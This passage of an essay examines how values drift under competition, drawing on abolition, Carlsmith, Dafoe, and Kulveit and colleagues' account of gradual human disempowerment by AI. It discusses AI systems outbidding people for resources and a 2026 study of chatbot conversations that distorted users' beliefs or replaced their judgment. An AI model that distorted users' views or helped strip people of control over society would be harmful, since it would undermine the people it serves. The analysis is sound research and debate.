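Abolition came about partly through argument. British campaigners collected testimony from sailors and former slaves, and published diagrams showing how tightly traders packed people into ships. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. But force mattered too. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and slavery in the United States ended after a civil war that the North won partly because it had more people and factories. If we judged abolition only by how it happened, our verdict would be mixed, since a larger Southern army might have preserved slavery without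 making it any more defensible.

The question about reflection has a clearer answer. Many slaveholders already believed cruelty was wrong and defended slavery with false claims, such as that the people they enslaved were naturally suited to it. A slaveholder who gave up those claims would have had good reason, by his own standards, to oppose slavery. Others presumably knew the claims were false but preferred the money, and reflection might not have changed their minds.

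The enslaved people did not need persuading. They made up most of the population of South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860, so it is misleading to say that "earlier generations" would have been horrified by abolition. Such claims often describe only the people in power.

The villager is a harder case. Whether she would accept her descendants' loss of faith depends on whether she would keep her own faith after learning what they know, and believers and atheists will expect different answers. Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules is easier, because very few people today would accept it however long they thought about it. The reply doesn't settle every case, but it shows that someone can condemn one change in values without condemning all of them. It works only if we are honest about what the earlier people would have concluded, and we will be tempted to imagine that a wiser slaveholder or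 villager would agree with us.

### When small differences become large

A similar problem arises between people alive at the same time. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith explains the fear that small differences in values could ruin the future. Two goals that match in ordinary life may diverge completely once somebody pursues one of them with enormous power. He quotes Alexander's comparison with train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track for a while, so it doesn't matter which train you take, but then they split and end in different cities.

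Suppose two people differ slightly in how they weigh suffering. One thinks a unit of suffering matters 4 times as much as a unit of happiness, and the other thinks it matters 6 times as much. Both would pay for a hospital, but suppose they could also fill a galaxy with people whose lives each contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. The first person values each life at 100 − 80 = 20 and wants as many as possible. The second values it at 100 − 120 = −20 and wants the galaxy empty.

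Reflection might make such differences worse. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of badly connected parts. Their final goals would then depend on accidents in how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this sounds like humans too. People with false beliefs eventually run into evidence against them, but nothing similar corrects their goals. If this is a reason to expect AI to end up with alien goals, it is also a reason to worry about other humans.

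Carlsmith's argument supports the claim that AI and human value change are the same kind of thing, but it makes one common reason for fearing AI, that small differences in values are always fatal, look extreme. If other humans are safe because their values are similar enough, an AI with roughly human values might be safe enough too. If they are safe because people stop wanting more for themselves once they have plenty, Carlsmith asks whether we could also make an AI's wants run out. Giving up the claim that small differences are always fatal makes a nearly human AI less frightening, but it does little to excuse a future without consciousness.

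Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips. He suggests the problem is largely about the balance of power. We don't know what most people would do if they ruled the universe, and we have checks and balances to keep anyone from gaining that much power. This counts against putting a single all-powerful agent in charge of the future, because slightly wrong values are most dangerous in an agent nobody can stop.

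Spreading power isn't enough either. A world of AIs that wanted staples and thumbtacks might be peaceful and full of trade but contain nothing we would value. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule everything.

One reader objected that if we fear agents with different values, we should also oppose ordinary population growth. Every new person reduces everyone else's share of power, but the reader doubted that his life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. This is a good answer to the claim that more agents with other values always make us worse off. It is less reassuring about the distant future, because newcomers today mostly produce more than they take, but nobody can produce more galaxies. The reader also accepted that AIs might be different if they were warlike or united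 against humans.

### Value erosion

Researchers in AI governance have adopted a version of the human worry. In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe begins with the familiar problem that companies racing to build AI may neglect safety because it slows them down. He argues that competition puts the same pressure on anything else that reduces performance. His present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, competition could help countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values to spread, which he calls value erosion.

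A catastrophe of this kind can happen without anyone intending it. Dafoe compares such risks to the harms that followed the invention of the combustion engine, including urban sprawl and climate change. No single careless or malicious person could have prevented those harms by behaving better.

Dafoe's (2022) handbook chapter, also titled *AI Governance*, gives an example of how the pressure works. In notes for an appearance before Congress, Mark Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not he was right, a country that accepts this kind of argument will find it hard to restrain any of its large companies.

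The chapter also estimates how much rivals might sacrifice, using a simple model in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. Each can rationally be expected to risk about a third of what the prize is worth. If a leader thought winning an AI race would be as good as a nuclear war would be bad, he might accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. Rational rivals might therefore sacrifice a frightening amount, though not everything. Dafoe warns that real leaders could do worse, because they may underestimate the risks or care too much about honour.

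He also answers the objection that competition has been good for humanity so far. Life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. It did improve after the industrial revolution, perhaps because machines made human workers more productive and countries needed educated, free and willing citizens to become rich and powerful. AI could end this if it replaced workers instead of helping them.

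If Dafoe is right, economic pressure may have helped to sustain freedom in industrial countries, and moral conviction might soon have to sustain it without that help. If American slavery was as profitable as Nintil says, its end gives some hope that moral conviction can prevail against economic pressure, although ending slavery also took an army.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument about workers to all of society. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for more than a century. If AI did the work, businesses might stop needing people as workers or customers, as Alexander had warned.

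Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, could be even more independent of its citizens. They might still vote, but they would have lost much of their power to strike or revolt.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins everyone who believes it usually dies out with them, but it might survive if machines could spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared their conversations with Sydney online, which put the character into the training data of later models, and it is now easy to make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The character did little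 harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

The result might be "relative disempowerment", in which people remain rich but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to survive. Bostrom similarly distinguished agents whose share shrinks from agents who die out.

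Companies and governments could cause this by adopting AI to avoid falling behind, even if no AI rebels. Repairing one part of society may also weaken another. For example, if the state supported everyone who lost their job, people would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They warn that countries that accept costly limits may fall behind those that don't, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

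People can lose influence without losing their values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any say in where civilisation is going. They might still love their children and make art. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models one person taking advice from an AI, calls this "goals intact and hands tied". It contrasts this with "hands free and aim moved", where people can still act but the AI has changed what they want. It leaves that second problem to future research. The fear of human value evolution is mostly about the second problem, because people could keep full control of their governments and companies but use them to pursue whatever competition had led them to want.

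### Replies and evidence from 2026

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both problems. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word. Some users later regretted sending such messages, in some cases saying "it wasn't me".

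The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases daily. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were sending feedback.

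Users rated these conversations higher than average. If companies train their models to earn good ratings, they may select for models that replace their users' judgment, even if nobody wants that result. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Sharma and colleagues also note that many people may simply like deferring to someone else, which need not be harmful.

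The philosopher Petr Jedlička is sceptical of the larger story. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, with each change strengthening the next and little serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly before the most powerful AI arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

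*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) contains a good example of the reasoning Jedlička criticises. In its scenario, institutions hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow, and people lose the ability to make those decisions and can then no longer challenge the AI. Each step is plausible, but people might notice their loss of skill and insist on making some of the decisions themselves.

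Jedlička's criticism is a fair warning against treating the outcome as inevitable, but it is less effective against the claim that the outcome is possible. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance would also have to succeed nearly everywhere, or the places that resisted might lose ground to those that didn't. Much the same applies to Bostrom's and Alexander's predictions, which also pay more attention to competition than to the people who might organise against it.

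### Why aligned AI would not be enough

Carlsmith's 2025 talk explains why these problems might not all disappear if engineers solved technical alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He separates the labour that gets something done from the values that direct it. If a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, but that work still serves the parent's love for their children. Similarly, AI could do nearly all the work in the world while human values directed it. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will almost certainly become uncompetitive as workers, but this doesn't by itself make their values uncompetitive.

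Good values might currently be at a disadvantage because it is hard to make an AI pursue them. For example, it is easier to train an AI to get clicks than to do good, because clicks are easy to count. Solving technical alignment would remove this disadvantage, but not those that come from the values themselves. If someone refuses to lie, a perfectly aligned AI will refuse to lie on their behalf, and may lose to an AI whose owner is willing to lie. This is one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

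Even a small cost of this kind adds up, as it did for the less patient investor. If two equally rich people have AIs that earn them 10 percent a year, and one spends 2 percent of her fortune each year protecting people who can't protect themselves, the other is more than six times as rich after a century, even though both AIs did exactly what their owners wanted.

Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets would reward good behaviour, because companies have to sell AI that people want to buy. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy whoever has money. If unconscious machines had most of the money, a market could serve their preferences perfectly and produce very little that was good.

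Selection would therefore continue among the owners of aligned AIs. Those who valued wealth or power for its own sake would have an advantage over those who wanted to use it for something else, and an obedient AI would help both groups equally. Owners could also come to value growth for its own sake after first wanting it only as a means. People would still have to agree on limits to this competition, though alignment would give them better tools for doing so.
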